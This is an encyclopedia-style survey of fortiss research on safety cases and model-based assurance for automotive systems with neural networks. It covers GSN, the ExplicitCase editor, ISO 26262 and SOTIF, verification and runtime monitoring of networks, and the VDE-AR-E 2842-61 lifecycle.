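# fortiss safety cases and model-based assurance for systems with machine learning

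## Safety cases linked to system models, 2013–2019

fortiss is a Bavarian state research institute that works on software-intensive systems, such as cars, aircraft and industrial machinery. It is a non-profit company in Munich with scientific ties to the city's Technical University. Bavaria funds it and, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Fortiss* profile, is the majority shareholder; the other owner is the Fraunhofer Society, a German organisation for applied research. Since 2013 researchers at fortiss have worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Their idea was to attach the argument to the same engineering models from which a team builds the system. From 2017 they extended the work to systems with neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data and not from rules that a programmer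 wrote down.

The models are the older part of this tradition. In model-based systems engineering, a team develops a system from linked models of its requirements, architecture and behaviour instead of from separate documents. fortiss does this with AutoFOCUS3, an open-source tool for developing embedded systems, the computers built into machines such as cars. *AutoFocus 3* (Hölzl and Feilkas, 2010) introduced the tool as a scientific prototype at the Technical University of Munich. An engineer describes a system as a set of components that react to inputs. The modelling language gives each description an exact meaning, including its timing, so software can verify properties of the model. *AutoFOCUS 3* (Aravantinos, Voss and colleagues, 2015) described a tool that by then covered requirements, software architecture, hardware platform and code generation. The tool is still in development,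 with release 2.29 dating from July 2026, though fortiss' *AutoFOCUS 3* page presents it as a mature prototype for research, teaching and case studies.

### Safety cases and the Goal Structuring Notation

An assurance case is an argument that a system has a particular property, such as security or robustness. When that property is safety, the argument is called a safety case. Engineers often draw these arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. The current reference is the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

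GSN has six main elements. A goal is a claim, drawn as a rectangle. A strategy explains how a group of smaller goals supports a larger one. A solution points to an item of evidence, such as a test report. Context gives the information a reader needs to interpret a goal or strategy, an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and a justification gives the reason for a choice. Two kinds of arrow connect these elements. "SupportedBy" arrows lead from goals down to evidence, and "InContextOf" arrows attach the context, assumptions and justifications.

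In a hypothetical example, a car has an emergency brake controlled by conventionally programmed software. A radar measures the distance to the nearest object ahead, and the program brakes hard when that distance falls below the stopping distance.

- Goal G1: The emergency brake software is acceptably safe in its operating conditions.
  - Context C1: Motorways, dry or wet, at up to 130 km/h.
  - Strategy S1: Argue over each hazard on the hazard list.
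    - Context C2: The list has two entries, braking hard without cause and braking too late.
    - Assumption A1: The list contains every credible hazard.
    - Justification J1: ISO 26262 also derives its safety goals from a hazard analysis.
    - Goal G2: The software brakes hard only when the radar reports an object within the stopping distance.
      - Solution Sn1: A formal verification result that covers every possible input to the software model.
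    - Goal G3: The software commands braking within 50 milliseconds of every such report.
      - Solution Sn2: A timing analysis of the program on the car's own control unit.

According to the diagram, G2 and G3 together are enough to establish G1. A reader who doubts this can question whether the hazard list is complete and whether the verified model matches the code in the car. G2 is suited to proof because the braking rule is written down and a verification tool can compare the program with it. However, both G2 and G3 concern what the radar reports rather than what is on the road.

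### What ISO 26262 and SOTIF cover

The standard ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The malfunction may come from a random hardware failure, such as a dead sensor, or a systematic failure, such as a programming mistake. The standard's part on the concept phase expressly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well these systems do their job when they work as designed.

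Salay and Czarnecki's *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), a report from the University of Waterloo, described the process that the standard prescribes. A team lists the hazards, assesses the risk of each, and sets a safety goal for each. It then refines each goal into functional requirements, then technical requirements, and finally hardware and software requirements. Each safety goal has an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent), and the requirements derived from the goal inherit its level. The team marks a requirement QM (quality management), which is not an ASIL, if it needs no special safety management.

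The ASIL determines how rigorous development must be. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 software methods in the standard, from coding guidelines to test coverage measures, each recommended more or less strongly depending on the ASIL. The principle is that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk from software failures to an acceptable level, and the standard does not focus on measuring the finished software's error rate directly.

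The safety case is one of the work products of this process. It contains the hazards, the safety goals, the path from each goal to the implementation, the results of verification and testing, and an argument that the lists of hazards and requirements are complete enough. fortiss' *Checkable Safety Cases* poster states that the safety case must also stay consistent with the other work products.

ISO 26262 addresses what happens when a system departs from its intended function, which it assumes is safe. ISO 21448 drops that assumption and addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO (2022) explains that a system that senses its surroundings can behave dangerously without any of the faults ISO 26262 addresses, for instance because it cannot perceive the environment correctly. It adds that this problem is particularly relevant to machine learning.

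The central term is "functional insufficiency", which covers insufficiencies of specification and performance insufficiencies. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in the specification, such as a failure to define how the car should treat an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. Either can have no effect until a specific circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakenly identifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake, and the insufficiency is the poor accuracy of the perception.

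SOTIF also covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee. If a driver switches on a highway function in a city, the car may miss a stop sign. ISO calls this direct misuse because it can itself trigger the dangerous behaviour. Falling asleep while supervising a driver-assistance system is indirect misuse, because it removes the person who would have corrected the system's error but does not cause that error. The standard does not cover deliberate abuse or cyberattacks.

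Developers using SOTIF sort driving scenarios into four areas, based on whether the system behaves hazardously in them and whether the developers know about them. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, a 2024 case study of a trajectory planner, describes the overall aim as reducing the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. Known ones are easier to handle because a team can reproduce them, change the design and test again. For unknown ones, the team has to estimate the remaining risk from evidence such as long drives and simulation, and watch for incidents in the field after release.

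*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) uses a scenario in which an automated vehicle approaches a row of parked vehicles with a pedestrian nearby. Suppose the pedestrian steps out at dusk, half hidden by a van, and the car does not brake because the neural network that detects people gives this one too low a score. The camera image is clean, the processor computes correctly and the code runs as intended, so the resulting collision falls under the SOTIF standard. The network's weakness on half-hidden people is a performance insufficiency, and the dusk and the van are the triggering condition. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) also stresses that such a weakness leads to a hazard only in specific scenarios, so the same network may pass every test on an open street. If a loose cable had blanked the camera instead, the collision would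 have fallen under ISO 26262.

The distinction between functional insufficiencies and systematic faults is partly a convention. ISO concedes that one could read a functional insufficiency as a systematic fault, but separates the two because their remedies differ. Salay and Czarnecki raise a further difficulty for perception. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so it is often unclear what the network would have to deviate from to count as faulty.

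### ExplicitCase

The fortiss work on safety cases predates the first published SOTIF document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), which appeared in January 2019 as the forerunner of the full standard. *Model-Based Safety Cases in AutoFOCUS3 (Tool Demonstration)* (Kelly, Cârlan and Voss, 2013) presented safety cases inside the modelling tool at a workshop on assurance cases in May 2013. A tool demonstration shows that the software exists and runs, but gives little evidence of whether it is useful. The GSN standard's step-by-step method for building arguments comes from Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis at York.

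Voss, Schätz and colleagues (2013) explained the reasoning behind the tool in *Towards Modular Certification using Integrated Model-Based Safety Cases*. In their approach, results from safety analyses, such as a fault tree that traces an accident back to combinations of component failures, are attached to the parts of the architecture they concern and serve as evidence in the safety case. The claims in the safety case in turn guide the design of the architecture. A year later, Khalil, Schätz and Voss (2014) addressed reuse in *A Pattern-based Approach towards Modular Safety Analysis and Argumentation*, noting that engineers who carry a proven safety mechanism over to a new system commonly reuse its safety case as well.

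This work led to ExplicitCase, an assurance case editor that is part of AutoFOCUS3. Its metamodel, derived from GSN, formally defines which elements an argument may contain and how they may connect. Each goal is a typed object with an identifier, a claim and a state, which software can inspect, rather than a rectangle with text as in an ordinary drawing program. An engineer creates an assurance case within an AutoFOCUS3 project by dragging elements into a diagram and connecting them.

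Engineers then link the argument to the system. *Fix reference to export images*, Diewald's update to the tool's help text, lists what they can link to: requirements, deployment models (which assign software to hardware), generated code, and simulation, test or formal verification results. A link can start from a whole element or from a single word in a claim. In the brake example, the word "software" in G2 could link to the component model of the brake controller, and Sn1 to the verification result for that component. Engineers can also attach ordinary documents, because a reviewer has little to judge in a diagram without explanatory text.

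Engineers can split a large assurance case into modules, usually one per subsystem, and connect them through "away" elements, which are references to a goal, solution or context in another module. For example, the radar could have its own module with the goal "the radar reports every vehicle ahead within 150 metres", and the brake module would contain an away goal that refers to it. Engineers cannot break that goal down inside the brake module because its support belongs in the radar module, and the reference works only if the original element is public. If the radar team replaces its evidence, the structure of the brake argument can stay the same.

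ExplicitCase also enforces rules while the engineer draws. fortiss' *ExplicitCase Assurance Case Editor* manual describes three of them:

- Between any two goals there must be a strategy. This is stricter than the GSN standard, which lets one goal support another directly. The developers' reason is that readers may interpret an unexplained step differently and overlook the assumptions under it.
- Only connections that GSN permits are possible. An engineer cannot, for example, attach a context to a justification.
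- No argument may be circular. If G2 rests on G3, then G3 cannot rest on G2, whether directly or through a chain of other goals.

The editor colours elements that are undeveloped or contain unfilled blanks. It also issues errors and warnings, for instance when someone changes a goal and should reconsider the evidence that supports it.

These checks establish only that an argument is well formed, so an argument that passes them can still be false. Suppose the hazard analysis for the emergency brake missed a third hazard, that the brakes stay locked after the obstacle has gone. Assumption A1 would then be false and G1 would no longer follow, but the diagram would still have a strategy in the right place, legal connections and no loop. The formal verification result behind G2 is much stronger than a drawing rule, but it also applies only to the model, and a person has to judge whether the model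 fits the car and whether G2 is the right thing to prove. SCSC also says that using GSN does not make an argument true. It leaves that judgment to the reader and recommends that reviewers actively look for counter-arguments.

Cârlan, Barner and colleagues (2017) gave the fullest account of the editor's purpose in *ExplicitCase*. They observed that the tools on the market served safety experts, while the engineers who design the system hold much of the knowledge about technical hazards. Linking the two kinds of model was meant to let safety experts draw on design information and let engineers see which safety claims depend on a design choice. They evaluated the approach using experience from a use case in a research project, and they thanked two engineers at IK4-Ikerlan, a Spanish research centre, for feedback on applying the tool in DREAMS, an EU-funded project. Such experience can show that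 people outside the development team were able to use the editor on a realistic system. It is weak evidence that the links save time or catch mistakes, because showing that would require a comparison with engineers working without them.

Two years later, Nigam, Tsalidis and colleagues (2019) presented further features in *ExplicitCase*: typed argument patterns, assessment of how much confidence an argument deserves, diagram export, and change impact analysis. A pattern is a reusable template with blanks, and typing restricts what can fill each blank, so a hazard cannot go where a component belongs. The abstract describes the features but reports no trial of them.

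Links to the system models are most promising for change impact analysis, because engineers keep altering the system that a safety case describes. Under the rules in Diewald's help text, an engineer marks an element of the argument as challenged, which turns it red, and the elements that the change might affect turn yellow. Challenging a solution might affect every goal that relies on it, and challenging a context might affect every element stated in that context, including those that inherit it from above. If the manufacturer wants to allow the emergency brake in cities, C1 changes and potentially the whole argument turns yellow, although the 50-millisecond timing result may hold in a city as well as on a motorway. The tool computes only this potential impact, so a safety engineer has to decide which yellow elements need new evidence. Nigam and colleagues proposed an earlier step that automatically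 detects when a change in an AutoFOCUS3 system model affects the assurance case.

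## Evidence about neural networks for a safety argument, 2017–2019

ExplicitCase lets an engineer support a goal with a test report or a verification result. In 2017 it was unclear what evidence to attach for a neural network, because a network has no written rules to compare with a requirement. Over the next two years, fortiss researchers developed several possible forms of evidence, some with the Japanese car-parts supplier DENSO and one with Audi.

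*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) adapted three concepts from existing certification standards to neural networks. Understandability normally means that an engineer can trace each piece of code to the requirement it implements. For a network, the paper proposed linking neurons to features of the input. Engineers normally establish correctness by testing a program's branches. If every neuron that can be on or off counts as a branch, the number of cases doubles with each neuron, so the paper turned to formal verification of chosen safety properties. Validity means that the specification itself is right. Training data serve as much of a network's specification, so they need checking too.

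The case study was a motion predictor for motorway driving, a network that takes 84 input values and suggests how the car should move. The abstract's example requirement is that the network must never suggest moving into the right lane when another vehicle is there. The case study checked a similar requirement for the left side, that the network must never suggest a large velocity to the left when a vehicle is on the left.

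Such a proof is possible because the network consists of simple pieces. A common type of neuron, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Both cases are linear, and a variable that is either 0 or 1 can select between them. This turns the whole network into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. A solver can then search for the largest leftward velocity over all permitted inputs with a vehicle on the left. If that maximum is below the limit, the property holds for all of those inputs, tested or not.

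Some of the trained networks did not satisfy the property, so a developer has to check each network rather than rely on the training procedure. The check also takes a lot of computation, because each neuron has two cases and the number of combinations doubles with every neuron. In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) conceded that exact methods like this one were not yet fast enough. Like the proof in the emergency brake example, this proof covers only what the sensors report, not what is on the road.

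### The argument behind nn-dependability-kit

Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018), in *nn-dependability-kit*, gathered the group's methods into an open-source toolbox and drew a simplified GSN diagram to show where each result belongs in a safety argument. The top goal is that the neural network functions correctly, under the assumptions that the hardware and the software have no faults. These assumptions exclude the malfunctions that ISO 26262 was written to address, leaving errors that come from the data and the training. The strategy is to divide the argument into four phases of the network's life cycle.

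| Phase | What has to hold | Evidence from the toolbox |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | The labels are correct and the data cover all operating scenarios | Scenario coverage and proposals for new test cases |
| Training and validation | The network is accurate in each scenario, and engineers understand its decisions | Measures of which parts of an image the network relies on |
| Testing and generalisation | The network copes with known disturbances and obeys written specifications | Perturbation tests and formal verification, alongside ordinary accuracy figures |
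| Operation | The network's decisions resemble ones from training | A monitor that warns when they do not |

According to a footnote, the diagram may be incomplete and is meant as a basis for extension. A missing subgoal would undo the top goal, just as a missing hazard did in the brake example. The diagram also depends on measurements for which nobody had set pass marks. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) gave formulas for most of these measurements and described a complete and validated set of metrics as the ultimate goal.

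### Do the data cover the scenarios?

ISO 26262 highly recommends that engineers derive test cases from equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that should behave alike. For a camera, experts might choose categories such as weather, road surface and number of lanes, and treat each combination as one class. The number of classes can become unmanageable, since twenty categories with three options each give about 3.5 billion combinations.

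The 2018 coverage paper proposes projection coverage, which counts pairs or triples of options instead of full combinations. An example in the metrics paper by Cheng and colleagues has three categories: weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), road surface (stone, mud or tarmac) and road shape (straight or curvy). These give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 full combinations. Two images, one of a straight stone road in sunshine and one of a curvy tarmac road in rain, cover 2 of the 18, or 11%.

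Each pair combines options from two different categories. Weather and surface form 9 pairs, weather and shape form 6, and surface and shape form another 6, for a total of 21. Every image covers three pairs, and the two images have none in common, so they cover 6 of the 21, or 29%. To increase coverage, the group's tool searches for the combination that would add the most uncovered pairs. Here a curvy mud road under clouds would add three, bringing the total to 9, or 43%. With so few categories there are more pairs than combinations, but the number of pairs grows far more slowly as categories are added. Twenty categories with three options each form 1,710 pairs, compared with 3.5 billion combinations.

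Cheng and colleagues connected their prototype to the driving simulator Carla to produce the proposed images. Carla sets up the weather, road and camera angle, then takes a snapshot. In a demonstration with six categories, they started with five images and covered every possible pair by adding six synthetic ones. The tool left out one impossible pair, a car in the second lane of a one-lane road.

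Eleven images were enough for full pair coverage, but nobody would release a perception system after testing it on so few. The measure reveals gaps in a data set, but it puts no upper limit on how often the network fails. A network could misread all eleven images and coverage would still be 100%. Pair coverage also misses hazards that need three conditions at once. A data set can contain pedestrians at dusk, pedestrians half hidden by vans, and vans at dusk, without a single half-hidden pedestrian at dusk. Counting triples would catch this gap, but it would require many more images and still miss hazards that need four conditions. Engineers can give important options a higher weight so that the tool requires more images of them, but experts choose both the weights and the categories. Coverage figures can't reveal a category that nobody thought to include, such as low sun.

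### What the network looks at, and how it handles noise

Two of the toolbox's measures test whether an image classifier relies on the right part of a picture. The tool covers small patches of the image one at a time and records the sensitive positions, where covering the patch pushes the network's confidence below a threshold. Interpretation precision is the share of sensitive positions that lie on the object. In an illustration from the metrics paper, a pedestrian image has nine sensitive positions, five of them on the body, so the precision is 5/9. The other four suggest that the network partly recognises the person by the surroundings. Occlusion sensitivity is the share of the object that is sensitive. The body takes up thirty positions, so its occlusion sensitivity is 5/30. All five sensitive positions on the body are on the head, so a sign in front of the head could stop the network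 from recognising the person.

The perturbation test adds disturbances to images and measures how much confidence the network loses. Cheng and colleagues applied seven kinds of disturbance to a photograph of the German sign that ends a no-overtaking zone. Gaussian noise, the random speckle of a poor sensor, cut the network's confidence in the right answer from 100% to 16.6% and changed its classification. Over the whole data set, snow and deliberately constructed adversarial noise had an effect, while haze and fog had almost none. A developer can use this result to add snowy images and train the network again. The test provides evidence of safety only for the disturbances it includes, at the strengths chosen for them.

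### Verifying the choice of the car to follow

Formal verification can cover all inputs of a defined kind if someone can specify what must not happen. The toolbox paper uses a component for which this is easy. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a distance from the vehicle in front, so it must identify that vehicle. One module draws boxes around the vehicles in the camera image, and another finds the lane. A neural network receives the lane and up to ten boxes, and outputs either the number of a box or "no target vehicle". If the camera sees eight vehicles, slots nine and ten are empty, and the network must not choose either.

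The toolbox proved within seconds that the network never selects an empty slot. It used static analysis, which is faster but less precise than the exact method of 2017. The analysis starts with the range of each input and computes the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer, through to the output. The computed ranges may be wider than the real ones but never narrower, so a forbidden output that lies outside them cannot occur.

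Engineers could state this property because the network's inputs are boxes, and "slot nine is empty" is a simple condition on numbers. The proof does not show whether the network picks the right car among the eight. Proving that would require a definition of the right car in every traffic situation, and for a network that reads raw pixels, even "car" has no such definition. Salay and Czarnecki's difficulty with specifying a pedestrian therefore also limits what formal verification can contribute to the argument.

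### A monitor for unfamiliar inputs

Once the car is on the road, the toolbox has no correct answers to compare the network's outputs with, so it checks whether the network is in a state it reached during training. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) built the monitor for this check in three steps.

1. After training, run the training images through the network again. For each image that the network classifies correctly, record which neurons in a layer near the output are on and which are off. The result is a string of ones and zeros, stored separately for each class.
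2. Enlarge each collection with all strings that differ from a recorded one in at most a chosen number of neurons. Without this tolerance, the monitor would flag many harmless variations.
3. In operation, look up the current string in the collection for the class that the network has just chosen, and warn if it is absent.

A binary decision diagram stores large sets of such strings compactly and keeps the lookup fast. The table gives the results for handwritten digits and for German traffic signs, where only the stop sign had a monitor.

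| Network | Neurons allowed to differ | Images that triggered a warning | Share of these that the network got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% |
| Traffic signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

A higher tolerance makes warnings rarer and more likely to indicate an error, but it also lets more errors through. The digit network misclassified 1.19% of the images, or 119 in 10,000. With no tolerance, the monitor would flag 766 of the 10,000, including about 82 of the errors. With a tolerance of two, it would flag 60, including about 19 of the errors, and miss the other 100 or so.

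Cheng and colleagues argued that their monitor would be easier to certify than a statistical detector, because a warning always means that no string from training is within the chosen distance. This guarantee concerns only similarity, not correctness. As the paper notes, the error shares in the table apply on the road only if the images there resemble the validation images, but a monitor for unfamiliar inputs matters most when they do not. The group also tried the monitor on a network that selects the car in front, but published no figures for it.

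### The Audi network

The most realistic test involved a network that Audi had developed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) described it in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* as a hot standby, a backup that runs alongside the main system. It uses camera images to compute the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face. The data came from one segment of the A9 motorway, in different lanes and weather conditions.

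The team wanted to prove statements such as "when the road bends right, the network never steers far to the left". Nobody can express "the road bends right" as a condition on pixels, and the full network was too complex to verify. They therefore trained a small second network that takes the neuron values of a layer near the output and classifies whether the road bends right. A solver then examined only the layers after that layer, searching for neuron values at which the second network detects a right bend while the main network steers far left.

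If such an analysis covers all conceivable neuron values, it finds counterexamples that correspond to no real road. The team therefore limited each neuron to its range on the training data, and sometimes also limited the differences between neighbouring neurons. A runtime monitor has to check that the neuron values stay within these limits while the car is driving, because the proof does not apply outside them. The proof also depends on the second network, and does not cover any right bends that network overlooks.

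Under these conditions the team could prove the statement about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on when the road bends right, and suspected that the network itself was the reason. They did not reach a proof for other conditions. When they trained a second network to report traffic in the adjacent lanes, it did little better than chance. Their explanation was that a network that outputs only a path discards unrelated information before its last layers.

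The paper lists "Audi Verifiable AI" among the projects that funded the work. It does not report the size of the network, the number of images, how long the proofs took, or whether the network ever steered a car. Its evidence for a safety case amounts to one conditional proof that rules out a gross error, and a failed attempt to rule out a subtler error that could also take a car out of its lane.

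### The toolbox and its methods after 2019

Two applications from 2019 and 2020 show which parts of the toolbox other developers could use. *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal images and another for detecting pedestrians and stationary vehicles in road tunnels. Both teams chose their measures in discussions with fortiss rather than using the GSN diagram to select evidence. Both skipped scenario coverage, because the retinal images had few labels and a tunnel hardly varies. They also skipped formal verification, because they did not understand the networks' features well enough to write down properties.

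The remaining measures did influence development. In the tunnel project, added noise cut the network's confidence by 95% on average, so the team trained new models on noisy images and kept the one that best withstood sensor noise. In the medical project, the monitor found a few images whose patterns had not occurred in training. The network had classified these images with at least 92% confidence, so a confidence score alone would not have revealed them. Sahu and colleagues credited the toolbox with making the networks more accurate and robust, but they had no comparable project without it.

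fortiss still presents the toolbox on its website. fortiss' *Open source toolbox to support safety engineering of neural networks* page lists uses in autonomous driving, medical imaging and space navigation. Researchers at the institute carried the themes into KI Absicherung, a project on AI for automated driving. According to fortiss' *KI Absicherung* page, they worked there on measures of how complete a test set is and on a safety argument for perception networks.

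The monitor has lasted the longest of the methods, though it needed some changes. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020), by then at DENSO, tested monitors of this family on a laboratory race track and found that slight changes, such as in lighting, could set off too many false alarms. The improved version calculates how much each neuron's activation could change if a training image changed slightly, and accepts all the resulting patterns. False alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice about as often as before. For a camera that takes ten images a second, this means a false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16.

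Other groups have since taken up the idea. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, described a version that stores the patterns as plain arrays and compares them in parallel on graphics processors, and ranked it among the best detectors of unfamiliar inputs at the time. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, reported that a separate method, which also accounts for each neuron's influence on the decision, outperformed 21 earlier ones on three image benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues wrote that a rigorous way to develop and validate such detectors was still missing. They counted their own demonstration as a bad example because it tested a network trained on digits with pictures of clothing as the only unfamiliar inputs.

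## A lifecycle and an argument pattern for machine learning, 2020–2022

The 2018 toolbox gave developers measurements to use in a safety argument, but did not specify when in a project to take them or what results would be good enough. ISO 26262 covers such matters for hardware and conventional software. From 2020, fortiss researchers tried to do the same for machine learning with a development lifecycle and a template for the safety argument.

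### Two shortcomings of the existing standards

Putzer and Wozniak (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, gave two reasons why ISO 26262 and SOTIF do not suffice for autonomous systems. First, the standards implicitly assume a closed environment, whereas an automated vehicle meets situations its designers did not imagine. Second, ISO 26262 does not define how to apply AI safely.

The second criticism is easier to defend. Other researchers had looked for software methods in the standard that also suit machine learning. Putzer and Wozniak cite Salay's analysis of 34 methods for developing software units, in which most carry over and seven need adapting. They object that this work covers only the AI component and leaves out how autonomy changes the engineering of the whole system.

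Their first criticism is weaker against SOTIF, which asks developers to estimate the risk from unknown scenarios. But their proposal adds an early phase for deciding what the machine, its user and everyone else on the road will each do.

### The reference lifecycle

The lifecycle puts development activities in a logical order and leaves the working method to the team:

1. **Initiation.** The team works out what to build, how people will use it and which requirements apply.
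2. **Solution level.** The team describes the product together with its users and surroundings.
3. **System level.** Engineers divide the product into subsystems, down to single control units.
4. **Technology level.** Specialists build the hardware, software and AI elements.
5. **Integration, verification and validation.** The team checks the system first, then the whole solution.
6. **Acceptance and release.** The team compiles the assurance case and decides on release.
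7. **Market surveillance.** The manufacturer watches the product in use and corrects problems.

Most of this follows ISO 26262 and the cross-industry standard it is based on, IEC 61508. The solution level is new. At this level, the team first describes the product as a black box, including how it shares tasks with its users. For an emergency brake, this description might specify whether the driver can override it and whether the design relies on the car behind keeping its distance. The team then divides the product's behaviour into skills, such as detecting objects and planning a path. Putzer and Wozniak place the origin of hazards at the solution level because most hazards arise only when a product interacts with its environment.

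Each requirement then has a trustworthiness performance level (TPL), much as a requirement in ISO 26262 has an ASIL. Each project chooses which properties "trustworthiness" covers, such as safety, security, privacy and usability. The TPL reduces them to a single scale for the people who build the component. These properties can conflict, as security and usability often do. Putzer and Wozniak call for special care in combining them but give no rule for doing so.

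### AI as a third technology

The lifecycle treats AI as a third technology beside hardware and software. In fortiss' *Artificial intelligence*, an interview about the resulting standard, Putzer explained that engineers learned to measure how often hardware fails at random, and later to keep mistakes out of software through systematic design. AI adds a third type of malfunction, related to uncertainty, which needs its own measures.

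The white paper gives a more practical reason. A network's requirements are implicit in its training data, so a reviewer cannot trace each one to its implementation the way they can in ordinary software.

Because AI methods differ so much, Putzer and Wozniak introduced the "AI Blueprint", a template process specific to one kind of AI. Every blueprint must accept the same inputs and return the same outputs, so that it fits into the lifecycle. Their example, for neural networks trained on labelled data, covers data preparation, network design, training and several rounds of verification, with separate data for training, validation and testing.

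Suppose the engineers of a hypothetical emergency brake require a network to detect every pedestrian within 40 metres, and give this requirement a high TPL. The AI developers choose and follow a suitable blueprint. They return the trained network with an argument for its trustworthiness and an uncertainty confidence indicator (UCI), a value for the trustworthiness achieved by their methods and measurements. If the UCI is too low for the TPL, the engineers could add a second sensor or allow the brake only on motorways.

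The scheme depends on this comparison, but the white paper gives no formula for the UCI and no table of the UCI required for each TPL, leaving the definition to later papers. *AI-Blueprint for Deep Neural Networks* (Wozniak, Putzer and Cârlan, 2021) then presented a process model that assigns methods and metrics to the phases of AI development to raise confidence in the result. A team that applies these methods and metrics still needs a threshold to know when it has done enough.

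### The German application rule

The lifecycle became the core of VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a technical rule published by VDE, the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies. Putzer and Wozniak wrote that their white paper inspired the rule, and fortiss says it led the rule's development. VDE's *Trustworthy AI* (2023) names Putzer, by then chief executive of cogitron, as co-chair of the working group. Since Putzer helped to write both the white paper and the rule, the rule is not independent evidence that the lifecycle works.

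Part 5 of the rule adopts the AI Blueprint by name and refers to existing standards for hardware and software. VDE lists neural networks, rule-based expert systems and the A* search algorithm as kinds of AI that could each have a blueprint. The argument for treating AI as a third technology, alongside hardware and software, is weaker for the last two. A programmer writes A* from an explicit description, so a reviewer can trace its requirements as in any other program.

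When four of the six parts were ready, Putzer expected companies in the rail, aerospace, automotive and IT industries to try the rule soon and help improve a second version. VDE announced the complete rule, almost 600 pages long, in September 2023. At that time, Putzer's co-chair, Ralph Welge, was still calling on industry to test it and said verification methods had gaps.

### A safety case pattern for learned components

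The lifecycle ends in an assurance case, but a team still has to construct the argument. In *A Safety Case Pattern for Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Wozniak, Cârlan and colleagues (2020) provided a pattern for arguing one part of it, that a machine learning component correctly implements its safety requirements. They integrated the pattern into a broader approach for building automotive safety cases and demonstrated it on a pedestrian avoidance system.

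The pattern is meant for arguing that a neural network meets its safety requirements, a task that ISO 26262 leaves open. The standard guides a team from hazards to safety goals and then to requirements for each component. In a pedestrian avoidance system, for example, the hazard might be that the car hits someone crossing the road. The safety goal would be to prevent this, and one resulting requirement might be that the camera component reports pedestrians in the car's path early enough to brake. These steps are much the same whether the component is a program or a neural network. To argue that a program meets the requirement, a team can cite the software methods that ISO 26262 recommends, but the standard has no equivalent methods for a network.

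Cârlan's *Experience in software and system engineering research and teaching* lists the pattern under a project on recognising pedestrians. Cârlan's tasks included identifying hazards, deriving safety requirements for the system and for machine learning, and building the system-level argument, using ISO 26262 and SOTIF. The project planned to train and test its networks mainly on synthetic images. An argument based on such tests also needs evidence that the synthetic images resemble real streets closely enough.

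The pattern covers how a component implements its requirements, not whether those requirements are complete. Its developers filled it in for a realistic function, but this does not show that an independent assessor would accept the result. Wozniak and colleagues did put the pedestrian safety case online for others to inspect.

The closest counterpart to the fortiss work is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Wozniak and colleagues cited two earlier papers on argument patterns by members of the York group. AMLAS combines a process with a set of safety case patterns, so developers build the argument as they build the component. fortiss covered the process in the AI Blueprint and the argument in the 2020 pattern. The fortiss pattern is part of an automotive approach, while AMLAS is not specific to cars.

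Researchers outside York have tried AMLAS on a similar problem. In *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2023) applied the six stages and 34 artefacts of AMLAS, together with SOTIF, to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. They found that both offer high-level guidance and that a team has to work out the details for each case. The York group has continued to develop the approach, most recently in Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues' *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025).

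### Can integrity levels carry over to machine learning?

Putzer and Wozniak's lifecycle adopts the integrity principle of ISO 26262, under which higher integrity levels require more rigorous development. That principle relies on experience. Engineers have used coding guidelines and coverage measures for decades and have some idea of what these prevent, but nobody has comparable experience with neural networks. A table could specify a certain pair coverage of the training data for the highest level, but no one knows how many collisions that coverage would prevent.

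In *Safe AI* (2022), Harald Rueß of fortiss and Simon Burton of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems raised a similar objection. They argued that fixed activities, criteria and metrics do not work well for AI, and that engineers need more practical experience before a standard prescribes anything as good practice. Rueß had promoted the VDE rule in the fortiss interview, and Putzer and Cârlan commented on the paper.

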